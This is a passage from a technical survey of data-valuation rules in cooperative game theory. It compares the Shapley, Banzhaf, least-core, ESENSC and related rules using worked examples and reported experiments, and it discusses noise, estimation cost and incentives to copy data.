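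The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2^(n−1), so it has the largest margin. Wang and Jia state the margins as γ for the leave-one-out value and γ × 2^(n/2−1) for the Banzhaf value, with the Shapley value in between. All three are too large by a factor of √2, because Wang and Jia count each payoff difference once in their proof although it involves two noisy payoffs, but the ratios between them are unaffected. With 20 players, the Shapley value's margin is 13 times the leave-one-out value's, and the Banzhaf value's is 512 times the leave-one-out value's.

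The Banzhaf value is not the only rule with the largest margin for a fixed n. Wang and Jia note that the weights q_s can also alternate between one number for even sizes and another for odd sizes, though they see no natural reason to value data that way. A semivalue defined for games of every size cannot alternate like this for every n. Adding a null player cannot change the other players' values, so the weights for n − 1 players are the sums q_s + q_(s+1) of the weights for n players. If, for every n, these sums are the same for all s, the rule is the Banzhaf value.

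The margin describes worst-case errors, but equal weights also minimise the variance of φ_i − φ_j when every score has an independent random error with the same standard deviation.

Both arguments assume that the values are computed from all 2^n coalitions. Wang and Jia acknowledge that with a sample of coalitions, the tolerable error also depends on the estimation method. The definition of a γ-distinguishable pair also requires a gap of at least γ at every coalition size, but Kwon and Zou found that the gap between clean and mislabelled points vanishes in large coalitions. With 200 points, the Banzhaf value puts nearly all its weight on coalitions of 85 to 115 other points, so its resistance to noise helps only if coalitions of those sizes still separate good data from bad.

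### Rankings can change only with four or more players

The formula for φ_i − φ_j also shows that the ranking depends only on the sums q_s + q_(s+1), as Li and Yu (2024) prove in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*. Two rules with the same sums must therefore give the same ranking.

With three players, the Shapley value's weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, and the Banzhaf value's are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Adjacent weights sum to 1/2 under both rules, so in any three-player game the two values differ by the same amount for every player. In the three-source example, each Shapley value is 0.0075 higher than the corresponding Banzhaf value. This difference can change the sign of a player's value but not the ranking of the players.

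With four players, the adjacent sums are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for the Shapley value and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4 for the Banzhaf value, so the rankings can differ. Suppose that G is a general data source and H is more specialised. H helps most when the model has already learned the basics from K or L, two similar sources. The expected accuracies are:

| Coalition | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
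| G | 0.66 |
| H, K or L | 0.60 each |
| GH | 0.72 |
| GK or GL | 0.70 each |
| HK or HL | 0.74 each |
| KL | 0.70 |
| any three | 0.78 each |
| all four | 0.80 |

G alone performs 0.06 better than H alone. H performs 0.04 better than G when each is combined with just K or just L, and they perform equally when combined with both. G's Shapley value is therefore higher than H's by 0.06/3 − 0.08/6, or about 0.007, but H's Banzhaf value is higher than G's by 0.08/4 − 0.06/4 = 0.005.

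| Rule | G | H | K | L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.30 |
| Banzhaf | 0.0825 | 0.0875 | 0.0725 | 0.0725 | 0.315 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A developer who could buy only one of the two sources would buy G under the Shapley value and H under the Banzhaf value.

Li and Yu use the adjacent sums to estimate values in two stages. They first give each player a ranking score, which is the sum of (q_(s−1) + q_s) × v(S) over all coalitions S that contain the player, except the grand coalition. In this sum, s is now the size of S. The ranking score differs from the player's value by the same constant for every player. In the three-source example, the ranking scores are 1.07 for both A and B and 0.89 for C.

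For the Shapley value, efficiency determines the constant because it requires the values to sum to 0.27. The three ranking scores sum to 3.03, so each is too high by 2.76/3 = 0.92. Subtracting 0.92 gives values of 0.15, 0.15 and −0.03. Under other rules, the total of the values isn't known in advance, so Li and Yu add an artificial player that never affects a payoff. Its value must be zero, so subtracting its ranking score from each real player's score gives that player's value.

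### One trained model for every player

The simple Monte Carlo method for the Banzhaf value uses each pair of trained models for only one player. Wang and Jia propose a method that uses every trained model for every player. It draws random coalitions, including each player with probability 1/2, and trains one model on each coalition. Player i's estimate is the average score of the coalitions that contain i minus the average score of those that do not.

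If each of the eight coalitions in the three-source example is sampled once, the four that contain A have an average score of 0.7275 and the four without A average 0.585. The difference, 0.1425, is A's exact Banzhaf value. The same eight scores give C's value, 0.6375 − 0.675 = −0.0375. To keep the largest error within a given bound, Wang and Jia's method needs a number of trainings that grows like log n, compared with n log n for the simple method.

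The estimates can still be noisy, because they compare averages of whole scores instead of directly measuring the small changes a single player causes. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, 10,000 trainings give each estimate a standard error of 0.0006. With 1,000 examples, the average Banzhaf value is only about 0.000015. Very harmful examples might stand out, but most of the ranking would be noise.

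Wang and Jia say this kind of reuse is unique to the Banzhaf value. They considered a version for other semivalues that multiplies each score by a weight, but rejected it because the weights become numerically unstable in large datasets. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, point out that reuse extends naturally to all such rules, though with high variance. To reduce the variance, they fit a simple model that predicts a coalition's score, compute that model's values exactly, and use sampling only for the part of the scores the model misses. For rules other than the Shapley value, this cut the average error by a factor of up to 390 compared with the best earlier method.

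Witter and colleagues also identify a practical drawback of dropping efficiency. The most popular regression methods for the Shapley value require the estimates to add up to v(N) − v(empty set). Similar regressions for other rules usually have to estimate the total, which adds error.

### How the Banzhaf value performed

Wang and Jia tested the rules on 13 datasets, using neural networks whose training involves chance. When they used the values to decide how often each example appeared in training, the Banzhaf value gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 11 datasets. The differences were modest, with accuracy across all 13 datasets averaging 0.778 with the Banzhaf value, 0.769 with the Shapley value and 0.761 when all examples had equal weight.

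The evidence on detecting wrong labels is mixed. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of data points with the lowest values. They report that the Banzhaf value performed best overall, and it came first on 6 of the 13 datasets, more than any other rule. But its average F1 score was 0.33, below the Shapley value's 0.35. The Banzhaf value beat the Shapley value on the four largest datasets, and the two were about even on the other nine.

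Wang and Jia left Beta Shapley out of the tests on those four datasets because its weights were numerically unstable with 1,000 or more points. Later researchers computed it for 2,000 points, so the limitation is in the implementation, not the rule.

### Merging two players

The Banzhaf value does not divide the full total, but it has a related property called 2-efficiency. If two players merge into one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. In the three-source example, A and B each have a Banzhaf value of 0.1425, for a sum of 0.285. If they merge, they add 0.30 to the empty coalition and 0.27 to C, an average of 0.285.

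To see why, let T be a random coalition of the remaining players. Under the Banzhaf value, the other member of the pair is present half the time, so

- φ_A = ½[v(T with A) − v(T)] + ½[v(T with A and B) − v(T with B)],
- φ_B = ½[v(T with B) − v(T)] + ½[v(T with A and B) − v(T with A)],

averaged over T. In the sum, the payoffs with only A or only B cancel, and v(T with A and B) − v(T) remains. This is the merged player's contribution.

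If each other player is present with probability t instead of 1/2, the separate values exceed the merged value by the average of

(2t − 1) × [v(T with A and B) − v(T with A) − v(T with B) + v(T)].

The bracketed term is negative when A and B overlap and positive when they reinforce each other. For a rule that draws t from a distribution, this excess is zero in every game only if t is always 1/2. The Banzhaf value is therefore the only semivalue under which merging two players never changes their total. Under the Shapley value, A and B together get 0.30 before the merger and 0.285 after it.

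A hospital therefore cannot change its total Banzhaf value by splitting its records between two legal entities, though it could change its total Shapley value this way. But merging two players can change the other players' values. When A and B merge, C's Banzhaf value rises from −0.0375 to −0.015, and the sum of all values rises from 0.2475 to 0.27. The property preserves only the merged pair's total, so it cannot replace the efficiency axiom when a buyer has a fixed sum to pay out. Witter and colleagues suggest that the property might be desirable when players interact strongly.

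### Other inclusion probabilities

The Banzhaf value includes each other player in the coalition with probability 1/2. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, let this probability be any number τ between 0 and 1. The method that reuses every trained model works for any τ strictly between 0 and 1, provided it samples coalitions by including each player with probability τ. At τ = 0 the value is the player's contribution to the empty coalition, and at τ = 1 it is the leave-one-out value. Computing either one for all n players takes only n + 1 trainings.

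Li and Yu choose τ with a model of the noise. Each player has two random factors, one that applies when the player is in the coalition and another when it is out, and the error in a coalition's score is the product of all n factors that apply. Let a be the variance of the "out" factor, b the variance of the "in" factor and c their covariance. If c is smaller than both a and b, the semivalue with the least worst-case uncertainty has

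τ = (a − c)/(a + b − 2c).

If a and b are equal, τ is 1/2, which agrees with Wang and Jia's result. If a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0, larger coalitions have less noisy scores and τ is 0.75, so the rule gives more weight to large coalitions. With these values and ten players, the error variance would be about 59,000 times as large for the empty coalition as for the grand coalition. Li and Yu accept that the noise model is idealised.

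They fitted the model to real training noise on two datasets, using only ten training points so that they could compute every value exactly. The formula gave τ of about 0.53 for both, and this τ produced the most consistent rankings and the lowest variance.

In a larger study, Li and Yu tried 21 values of τ on 20 datasets, most of them with 1,000 training points, 20% of which had wrong labels. They ranked the points with ten different random seeds and measured how well the rankings agreed. They also measured how well each rule found the wrong labels. The best τ varied widely:

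| Dataset | Best τ for consistent rankings | Best τ for finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| letter | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| wind | 0.00 | 0.05 |

For each purpose, the ordinary Banzhaf value, τ = 0.5, was best on only one of the 20 datasets. Li and Yu conclude that no single rule is best everywhere. For finding wrong labels, however, the best τ was 0.05 on 13 of the 20 datasets, which supports Kwon and Zou's preference for small coalitions. Consistency alone is a poor basis for choosing a rule, because a rule can give the same unhelpful ranking every time.

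The comparison favours the weighted Banzhaf values in two ways. Li and Yu picked the best τ after seeing the results, and they have no reliable way to predict it for a large dataset. They also gave every method 400,000 trainings, but only the weighted Banzhaf estimates used each training for every player. With 1,000 points, the Beta Shapley estimates used only about 200 contributions per point, so part of their inconsistency comes from the estimation method, not the rule.

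Lin and colleagues introduced a related estimator, the average marginal effect, in 2022. As Li and Yu describe it, the program draws t from a chosen distribution, includes each point with probability t, trains and scores a model, and repeats. It then regresses the scores on indicators for which points were in each training set, with the indicators scaled according to t. The coefficients estimate the semivalue for that distribution. The method doesn't work for the Shapley value, because the scaling involves the average of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is infinite when t is uniform.

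### Weights for input features

The same choice arises when the players are the input features of a trained model. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) defines a coalition's payoff as the expected prediction when only that coalition's features are known, minus the average prediction. The grand coalition contains every feature, so its expected prediction is the actual prediction. Under the Shapley value, the shares therefore add up to the actual prediction minus the average one.

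Kwon and Zou argue that this division can misidentify the most influential feature. They judge an ordering of the features by how closely the first few recover the model's prediction. For example, a model might predict 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the prediction is −0.5. If we know only x₁, the expected prediction is 2.1, and if we know only x₂, it is −3.8. Feature 1 alone gives the closer estimate, but feature 2 looks more influential because its Shapley value is larger in magnitude (−3.2, compared with 2.7 for feature 1).

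The leave-one-out values, 3.3 and −2.6, rank the features better. With two features, the size of one feature's leave-one-out value equals the error that remains when we know only the other. But these values sum to 0.7, so a reader can no longer add them up to explain how the model arrived at −0.5.

WeightedSHAP tries several ways of weighting coalitions by size and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user chooses. If the Shapley weights are among them, the result can't be worse than the Shapley value on that measure. In a simulation with 100 correlated features, Kwon and Zou summed the errors in recovering the prediction as they included more features. The total was 0.77 for WeightedSHAP, 1.49 for the leave-one-out value and 1.65 for the Shapley value.

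Here, contributions to the largest coalitions were the most informative, the opposite of what Kwon and Zou found for training data. They were also the hardest to estimate, which is why WeightedSHAP averages over several sizes. On real data, it recovered predictions with fewer features than SHAP. On a fraud dataset, 14 features were enough to score 0.995 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, a level the Shapley ordering never reached. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure a good explanation, so two users with different measures can end up with different weights for the same prediction.

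## Rules that keep the full total and give up something else

Any rule other than the Shapley value that divides the full total must break symmetry, linearity or the null player axiom. Breaking linearity is a particular problem when the payoff is an expected performance, because a player's share of the mean score may then differ from the mean of its shares of the individual scores.

### Rescaling a semivalue

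The simplest way to get a new rule that divides the full total is to compute a semivalue and then correct its sum. We can multiply every value by the same number or add the same number to every value. In the three-source example, the total to divide is 0.27:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.1425 | 0.1425 | −0.0375 | 0.2475 |
| Banzhaf, multiplied by 1.091 | 0.1555 | 0.1555 | −0.0409 | 0.27 |
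| Banzhaf, plus 0.0075 each | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Leave-one-out, multiplied by 1.174 | 0.1526 | 0.1526 | −0.0352 | 0.27 |
| Leave-one-out, plus 0.0133 each | 0.1433 | 0.1433 | −0.0167 | 0.27 |

Adding a constant to the Banzhaf values gives the Shapley values here only because there are three players.

Both corrections can fail badly. Suppose that D and E are copies of each other, that having either or both raises accuracy by 0.20, and that a third source never changes accuracy. Removing any one source from the full set leaves accuracy the same, so all three leave-one-out values are 0, and no multiplier can make them sum to 0.20. Adding the same constant to each value gives every source about 0.067, so the useless source receives a third of the total.

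Game theorists call the multiplied version of the Banzhaf value the normalised Banzhaf value. In *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value*, van der Laan and van den Brink (1998) characterise it with new axioms, because it fails some of the axioms behind the ordinary Banzhaf value. For example, it fails 2-efficiency, because A and B together get 0.311 under the normalised rule but would get 0.285 if they merged.

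The rescaled Banzhaf value also loses linearity, because the multiplier depends on the payoffs. Suppose a test has two questions and the training data come from three sources, P, Q and R. A model answers the first question correctly whenever its data include P, and the second only if its data include all three sources. After rescaling, P gets all the credit for the first question, and each source gets 1/3 for the second. Averaging over the two questions gives P 0.667 and the others 0.167 each. If we instead start from the average score on the test, the Banzhaf values are 0.625, 0.125 and 0.125, which rescale to 0.714, 0.143 and 0.143. The total is 1 either way, but each source's credit depends on whether we average or rescale first. The same difference arises if the two questions are replaced by two equally likely outcomes of a random training run.

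Multiplying can also reverse the signs of the shares, as it does when a model is worse than guessing, and it is unstable when positive and negative values nearly cancel. In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) study both problems for input features, using a proportional rule that rescales the change each feature makes on its own. In one of their examples, two features change a prediction by 10 and −9 separately and by 15 together. The separate changes sum to 1, so the multiplier is 15 and the shares are 150 and −135, while the Shapley values are 17 and −2.

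### The least core

Another approach is to look for a division in the core, meaning one that gives every coalition at least the payoff it would get on its own. Because good sources usually overlap, there is usually no such division. In the three-source example, A and B would each need at least 0.20 and C at least 0, but there is only 0.27 to divide.

The least core is the nearest substitute. With payoffs measured from the baseline, it consists of the divisions x_1, ..., x_n that solve a linear program:

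- minimise e,
- subject to x_1 + ... + x_n = v(N),
- and, for every coalition S, (the sum of x_i over the members of S) + e ≥ v(S).

The number e is the largest shortfall of any coalition. In the example, the single-source constraints determine e: x_A + e ≥ 0.20, x_B + e ≥ 0.20 and x_C + e ≥ 0. Adding them gives 0.27 + 3e ≥ 0.40, so e is at least 0.0433. At that value all three hold with equality, and the shares are 0.1567 for A, 0.1567 for B and −0.0433 for C. The pairs' constraints also hold. For instance, A and B together get 0.313, more than the 0.30 they could reach without C. Under the Shapley value, the largest shortfall is 0.05, the gap between the 0.20 that A gains alone and its share of 0.15.

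Yan and Procaccia (2021) proposed the least core for data valuation in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*. They argue that if values serve as payments in a market, no group of sellers should do better by leaving. They also cite behavioural studies in which the core predicted how people divide payments in markets, while the Shapley value had weaker support. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses the least core for a similar reason, to pay the creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content without systematically underpaying any group of them. This argument holds only if the payoff v(S) is what the members of S could earn on their own, so an accuracy gain of 0.20 gives A a reason to leave only if a buyer would pay A for it.

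The least core can contain many divisions. Suppose two sources are useless separately but raise accuracy by 0.20 together. Any split of the 0.20 that gives neither source a negative share solves the program with e = 0. Yan and Procaccia choose the division with the smallest sum of squared shares, which here is 0.10 each. This division, called the egalitarian least core, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom but not linearity.

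The test with two questions shows how much that can matter. For each question separately, the egalitarian least core agrees with the Shapley value:

| Rule | Dividing each question, then averaging | Dividing the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.714, 0.143, 0.143 |
| Egalitarian least core | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 |

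For the average score, P needs at least 0.5 to match what it earns alone, and minimizing the sum of squares splits the rest equally between Q and R. Yan and Procaccia doubt that linearity is essential, since we can define one game on the whole test set from the start. That settles which calculation to use, but the parties must agree on the average in advance, and P would prefer a separate division for each question. Yan and Procaccia also note that a weaker property holds. If one division leaves no coalition more than e_1 short in one game, and another leaves none more than e_2 short in a second game, the sum of the divisions leaves none more than e_1 + e_2 short in the combined game.

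Noise affects the least core unevenly, because only the tightest constraints determine it. If the measured gain of A alone is too high by 0.03, A's share rises by 0.02 and the other two shares each fall by 0.01, twice as much as the Shapley values would change. But an error of up to 0.016 in the score of A and C together has no effect.

### Computing and testing the least core

The linear program has a constraint for every coalition, so Yan and Procaccia solve it using only the constraints for a random sample of coalitions. If the sample size is of order (n + log(1/Δ))/δ², the result violates at most a fraction δ of all the constraints with probability at least 1 − Δ. For 1,000 data points and a δ of 0.05, this is about 400,000 coalitions times a constant. The bound on violated constraints does not guarantee that any individual share is accurate. The nucleolus, a refinement that also minimises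 the second-largest shortfall, then the third-largest and so on, always gives a single answer. But Yan and Procaccia prove that even approximating it can require a number of payoffs that grows like 2^(n/3).

In their experiments, the least core compared favourably with Shapley estimates when computation was limited. Later tests are mixed. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the experiments and found that the least core was better at identifying the most valuable points, though its 0.5% accuracy advantage on real images was inconclusive. The two rules were similar at identifying the least valuable points, and the Shapley estimates were around 50% better at detecting flipped labels. They also found that the original code had an extra constraint, which their own version left out, that no payment may be negative. In the three-source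 example, that constraint would give A and B 0.135 each and C nothing, so the rule could no longer mark C as harmful.

*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) compares the least core with the Shapley value, letting each method evaluate up to 50,000 payoffs. The data points that the least core ranked highest generally affected the model more than those that the Shapley value ranked highest, but the reverse was true on one dataset.

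### Nonlinear rules that also drop the total

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, trace a weakness of the least core to the efficiency axiom. Because the shares must sum to v(N), a lower limit on what a coalition S receives is also an upper limit on what everyone else receives. A group can get at most e more than the payoff lost when it leaves, even if its members do well in smaller coalitions. Li and colleagues therefore drop efficiency along with linearity.

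These rules find the additive formula that best fits the payoffs. The formula predicts the payoff of a coalition S as a constant b plus the sum of its members' values, and the rule chooses b and the values to minimise the p-norm of the errors over all 2^n coalitions. With p = 2 it minimises the sum of squared errors, which gives the Banzhaf value. With p = ∞ it minimises the largest error. If several solutions are equally good, the rule takes the one with the smallest sum of squares.

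Li and colleagues prove that these rules keep four properties for every p above 1, including ∞:

- Consistency: a player who adds the same amount c to every coalition gets c, and its presence does not change the other players' values. With c = 0, this includes the null player axiom.
- Equal treatment, which is symmetry.
- Monotonicity: a player who never lowers a payoff has no negative value, and a player who never raises one has no positive value.
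- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing.

With more than two players, the rules are linear only when p = 2. The rule with p = 1 fails consistency. The egalitarian least core satisfies efficiency and all four properties.

In the three-source example, the rule with p = ∞ gives the Shapley values, 0.15, 0.15 and −0.03, with no error above 0.025. But the rule does not always preserve the full total. In a three-player majority vote, its best additive formula gives each player 0.5, as the Banzhaf value does, so the values sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

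Li and colleagues also argue against linearity. They judge a ranking by adding the players from the highest value to the lowest and summing the payoffs along the way. They found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible, but in the sum of the two games it is the worst possible. The payoffs in those games jump irregularly between −10 and 9, so the example proves that such a failure can occur but doesn't show that it is likely with model performance.

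Their experiments ranked the input features of tree models on 12 datasets. The 5-norm rule beat the best of ten Beta Shapley rules, including the Shapley value, on 8 datasets. The egalitarian least core, which keeps the full total, beat the best of those ten on 6. Dropping the total therefore helped only moderately here, and no rule was best on every dataset.

### Equal-surplus rules

Two older rules add the same constant to every player's value so that the values sum to the full total. The equal surplus rule starts with each player's payoff alone, minus the baseline, and divides the remainder of the total equally. In the three-source example, the separate gains sum to 0.40, which is more than the total, so the rule subtracts 0.0433 from each gain, and the shares equal those of the least core. The egalitarian nonseparable contribution starts with the leave-one-out values instead and gives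 0.1433, 0.1433 and −0.0167. Averaging the two rules' shares gives 0.15, 0.15 and −0.03, which are the Shapley values.

All three rules are linear and divide the full total, but they can give a null player a nonzero share. Hiraki and colleagues modify the average to prevent this. Their rule, ESENSC, first gives each player the average of its contribution to the empty coalition and its leave-one-out value. Players for whom both of those numbers are zero get nothing, and the others split the remainder equally.

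Because it uses only the smallest and largest coalitions, the rule needs just 2n + 2 payoffs. For 100 sources, that means about 200 trainings, while the exact Shapley value needs 2^100. The saving comes at the expense of everything in between. In the earlier four-source example, H was more valuable than K or L because it worked especially well in pairs:

| Rule | G | H | K | L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
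| Shapley | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.30 |
| ESENSC | 0.0975 | 0.0675 | 0.0675 | 0.0675 | 0.30 |

ESENSC cannot distinguish H from K and L, because all three have the same payoff alone and the same leave-one-out value.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that, for any number of players except three, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. The first two are efficiency and the null player axiom. The third requires the rule to match the Shapley value in games where players interact only in pairs, and the fourth limits the rule to 2n + 2 payoffs. The fifth is a weaker version of an axiom that the Shapley value satisfies. The full axiom says that if the difference between two players' marginal contributions to every coalition is the same in two games, the difference between their values must also be the same. ESENSC satisfies this only when both players share in the remainder in both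 games and the set of players sharing it doesn't change.

That condition is a weak point when scores are noisy. Suppose that three sources are copies of one another, each worth 0.20 alone and nothing more together, and a fourth source is useless. ESENSC gives the copies 0.067 each and the useless source 0. If noise makes the useless source's leave-one-out value 0.001 instead of 0, it takes a share of the negative remainder. Its value drops to about −0.025, a change about 25 times as large as the error, and the copies get about 0.075 each.

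In tests on housing data, ESENSC closely matched exact Shapley values for input features. Hiraki and colleagues did not test it for valuing training examples, where models trained on a single example often fail and leave-one-out values can be mostly noise.

### Unequal treatment by order of arrival

A rule can also keep linearity, the null player axiom and the full total by giving up symmetry. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, call a rule reasonable if, in games where joining never lowers a coalition's payoff, each player's share lies between its smallest and largest marginal contribution. They show that every linear, reasonable rule that divides the full total gives each player a weighted average of its marginal contributions over the orders in which players can join, so these rules differ only in the probability they assign to each order.

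Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, use this freedom when some data clearly come before others. They divide the data into ordered classes and average only over orders in which earlier classes arrive before later ones. If source A is the original and B and C come later, A gets its full separate gain of 0.20. B then adds 0.10 or 0.13, depending on whether C is already present, and gets the average, 0.115. C gets −0.045.

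The shares still sum to 0.27. They also satisfy a stronger form of efficiency, in which the shares of each class add up to the gain it produced when it arrived. A's class gets 0.20, and the class of B and C gets 0.07. Zheng and colleagues propose this for data that arrive in a stream and for altered copies of existing examples, which should get credit only for what they add.

The drawback is that A gets almost twice as much as B for equally good data. The difference can be much larger when the learning curve flattens. In the earlier case where k examples raise accuracy by 0.4k/(k + 10), suppose that 100 examples arrive first and 900 later. The early examples are worth about 0.0036 each and the later ones about 0.000036 each, a hundredth as much. This gap is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much the later data added, but it is harder to defend if a developer could have bought all the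 data at the same time.

### Copied data

Equal treatment also lets a party raise its share by copying its data. Suppose two parties hold identical data, and either dataset alone earns the full payoff of 1. Each gets 1/2. If party 1 registers a copy of its data as a third player, the three players are interchangeable. Symmetry and efficiency then require 1/3 for each, so party 1's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With more copies, its share approaches 1. This argument does not use linearity, so the egalitarian least core and the normalised Banzhaf value have the same problem.

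Suppose an owner adds a copy of its source, and the copy does not change any model that already includes the original. Let Δ_j be the owner's average contribution when its source is the j-th to join. In the owner's total Shapley value, the weight on Δ_j then changes from 1/n to 2(n − j + 1)/(n(n + 1)). With three sources, the weights change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Copying shifts weight towards contributions to small coalitions, so it raises the owner's total credit whenever its contributions shrink as the coalition grows.

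If A copies itself, its total rises from 0.15 to 0.162, while B's share falls from 0.15 to 0.141 and C's from −0.03 to −0.0325. Even C, whose share is negative, can benefit from copying itself, which would raise its total from −0.03 to −0.025. Zheng and colleagues show that someone who duplicates an entire dataset gets half of the total without adding any information.

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, discourage copying by discounting similar data. They multiply each player's Shapley value by exp(−λs), where s is the sum of the player's similarities to all the other players, each measured from 0 to 1. With λ = ln 2, each identical copy halves the value. Suppose that an owner holds k versions of the same data, including the original, and that the data never lower a payoff. Each version's Shapley value is at most what the original had before copying, and the discount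 divides it by a further 2^(k−1). The owner's total payment is therefore at most k/2^(k−1) times what it was before. This factor is 1 for two versions, 3/4 for three, and keeps falling as k grows, so copying never increases the owner's payment.

The rule no longer divides the full total:

| Rule | Party 1 before | Party 2 before | Party 1 after copying | Party 2 after copying | Sum after copying |
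|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Similarity discount | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

The discount leaves half of the payoff undistributed even before anyone copies anything, because the two parties' data are identical. Two honest hospitals with similar patients would lose money for the same reason. Party 1 can also hurt party 2 by copying, and party 2 loses more than party 1 does. Scaling the discounted values up to the full total would give each of the three players 1/3 again and restore the gain from copying.

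Asymmetric Data Shapley avoids the conflict by placing copies in a later class, where they earn nothing. Parties 1 and 2 keep 1/2 each, and the payments still sum to 1. But the operator has to know which data are copies and which came first, and cannot learn this from the payoffs.

### Dividing the best achievable total

The remaining option is to change the total, since some players may do better without the others, as A and B do without C. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) replaces v(N) with the largest total payoff the players can produce by splitting into separate groups. In one of its examples, three players who own parts of a transport network earn 6 together. If player 1 works alone and players 2 and 3 work as a pair, the three can ship two loads at once and earn 3 + 4 = 7, so a planner should divide 7.

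When cohesive efficiency is applied to gains in accuracy over guessing, the best split puts each source in its own group, for a total of 0.20 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.40. No classifier has that gain, because three separate models with accuracies of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.50 don't combine into one with an accuracy of 0.90. The total also depends on the baseline, since adding the accuracies themselves gives 1.90. Cohesive efficiency makes sense for data only if the payoff is money and the separate models can be sold to separate customers.

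Even then, it conflicts with linearity. The proof by Béal and colleagues uses a game in which two players earn a positive payoff only together, and the same game with every payoff reversed in sign. The best total is the joint payoff in the first game and zero in the reversed game, where the players do better apart. The two games add up to a game in which every payoff is zero, but their best totals add up to more than zero.

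Béal and colleagues offer two ways to share the new total. One computes the Shapley value after replacing each coalition's payoff with the best total that its members could produce in separate groups. The other gives every player its ordinary Shapley value plus an equal share of the improvement in the total. In the example, the first gives A, B and C 0.20, 0.20 and 0. The second gives them 0.193, 0.193 and 0.013, so C gets a positive value although it only does harm. Null players can also get a positive value under the second rule, because every player gets an equal share of the improvement.

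For a developer who will use only one model, the payoff of the best single coalition is a better replacement for v(N). We can define the payoff of S as the highest expected accuracy of any model trained on S or a subset of it, so the developer may discard data. In the example, A and B then get 0.15 each, and C gets 0 because the developer leaves it out. The shares add up to 0.30, the gain of the model that the developer would use.

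This rule also gives up linearity, and it is vulnerable to noise because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If two coalitions are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the higher score exceeds the true mean by about 0.017 on average. To avoid dividing a gain that doesn't exist, the developer has to retrain and retest the chosen coalition.

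### The rules and the axioms

The table's second column gives the answer for the total v(N) − v(empty set) unless it names another total. "Linear" means linear in the payoffs, with the data held fixed.

| Rule | Divides the full total | Null player gets zero | Symmetric | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value with forbidden coalitions | no | yes | if the restrictions are | yes |
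| Distributional Shapley value | on average over datasets | yes | yes | yes |
| In-Run Data Shapley, computed exactly | yes, the fall in loss in one run | yes | within a training step | yes |
| Federated Shapley value | yes, the actual improvement | yes | on average over client selections | yes |
| Completed federated value, with perfect completion | no, the improvement with all clients | yes | yes | yes |
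| Leave-one-out, Banzhaf, weighted Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values | no | yes | yes | yes |
| WeightedSHAP | no | yes | yes | no |
| Semivalue multiplied to reach the total, such as the normalised Banzhaf value | yes, unless the values sum to zero | yes | yes | no |
| Semivalue plus an equal amount, such as the equal surplus rule | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Egalitarian least core | yes | yes | yes | no |
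| ESENSC | yes | yes | yes | no |
| p-norm rules, p above 1 and not 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shapley value with a similarity discount | no | yes | if similarities are equal | yes |
| Shapley value of the best split into groups | the best total over all splits | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley value plus an equal share of the improvement from splitting | the best total over all splits | no | yes | no |
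| Shapley value when the developer may discard data | the gain of the best coalition | yes | yes | no |

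## Paying, ranking and selecting: where the total matters

A market operator who uses data values to pay contributors has a fixed sum to pay out. An engineer who uses them to look for faulty records needs only a ranking, and a developer who uses them to choose a smaller training set needs to know which data work well together.

### Dividing a fee

The hospital data market that Jia and colleagues describe has to split each analyst's fee among the patients. If the payments total more than the fee, the market makes a loss, and if they total less, somebody other than the patients keeps the difference. *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility* (2022) starts from the same problem of dividing a buyer's reward for pooled data, and treats the efficiency axiom as a rule about revenue.

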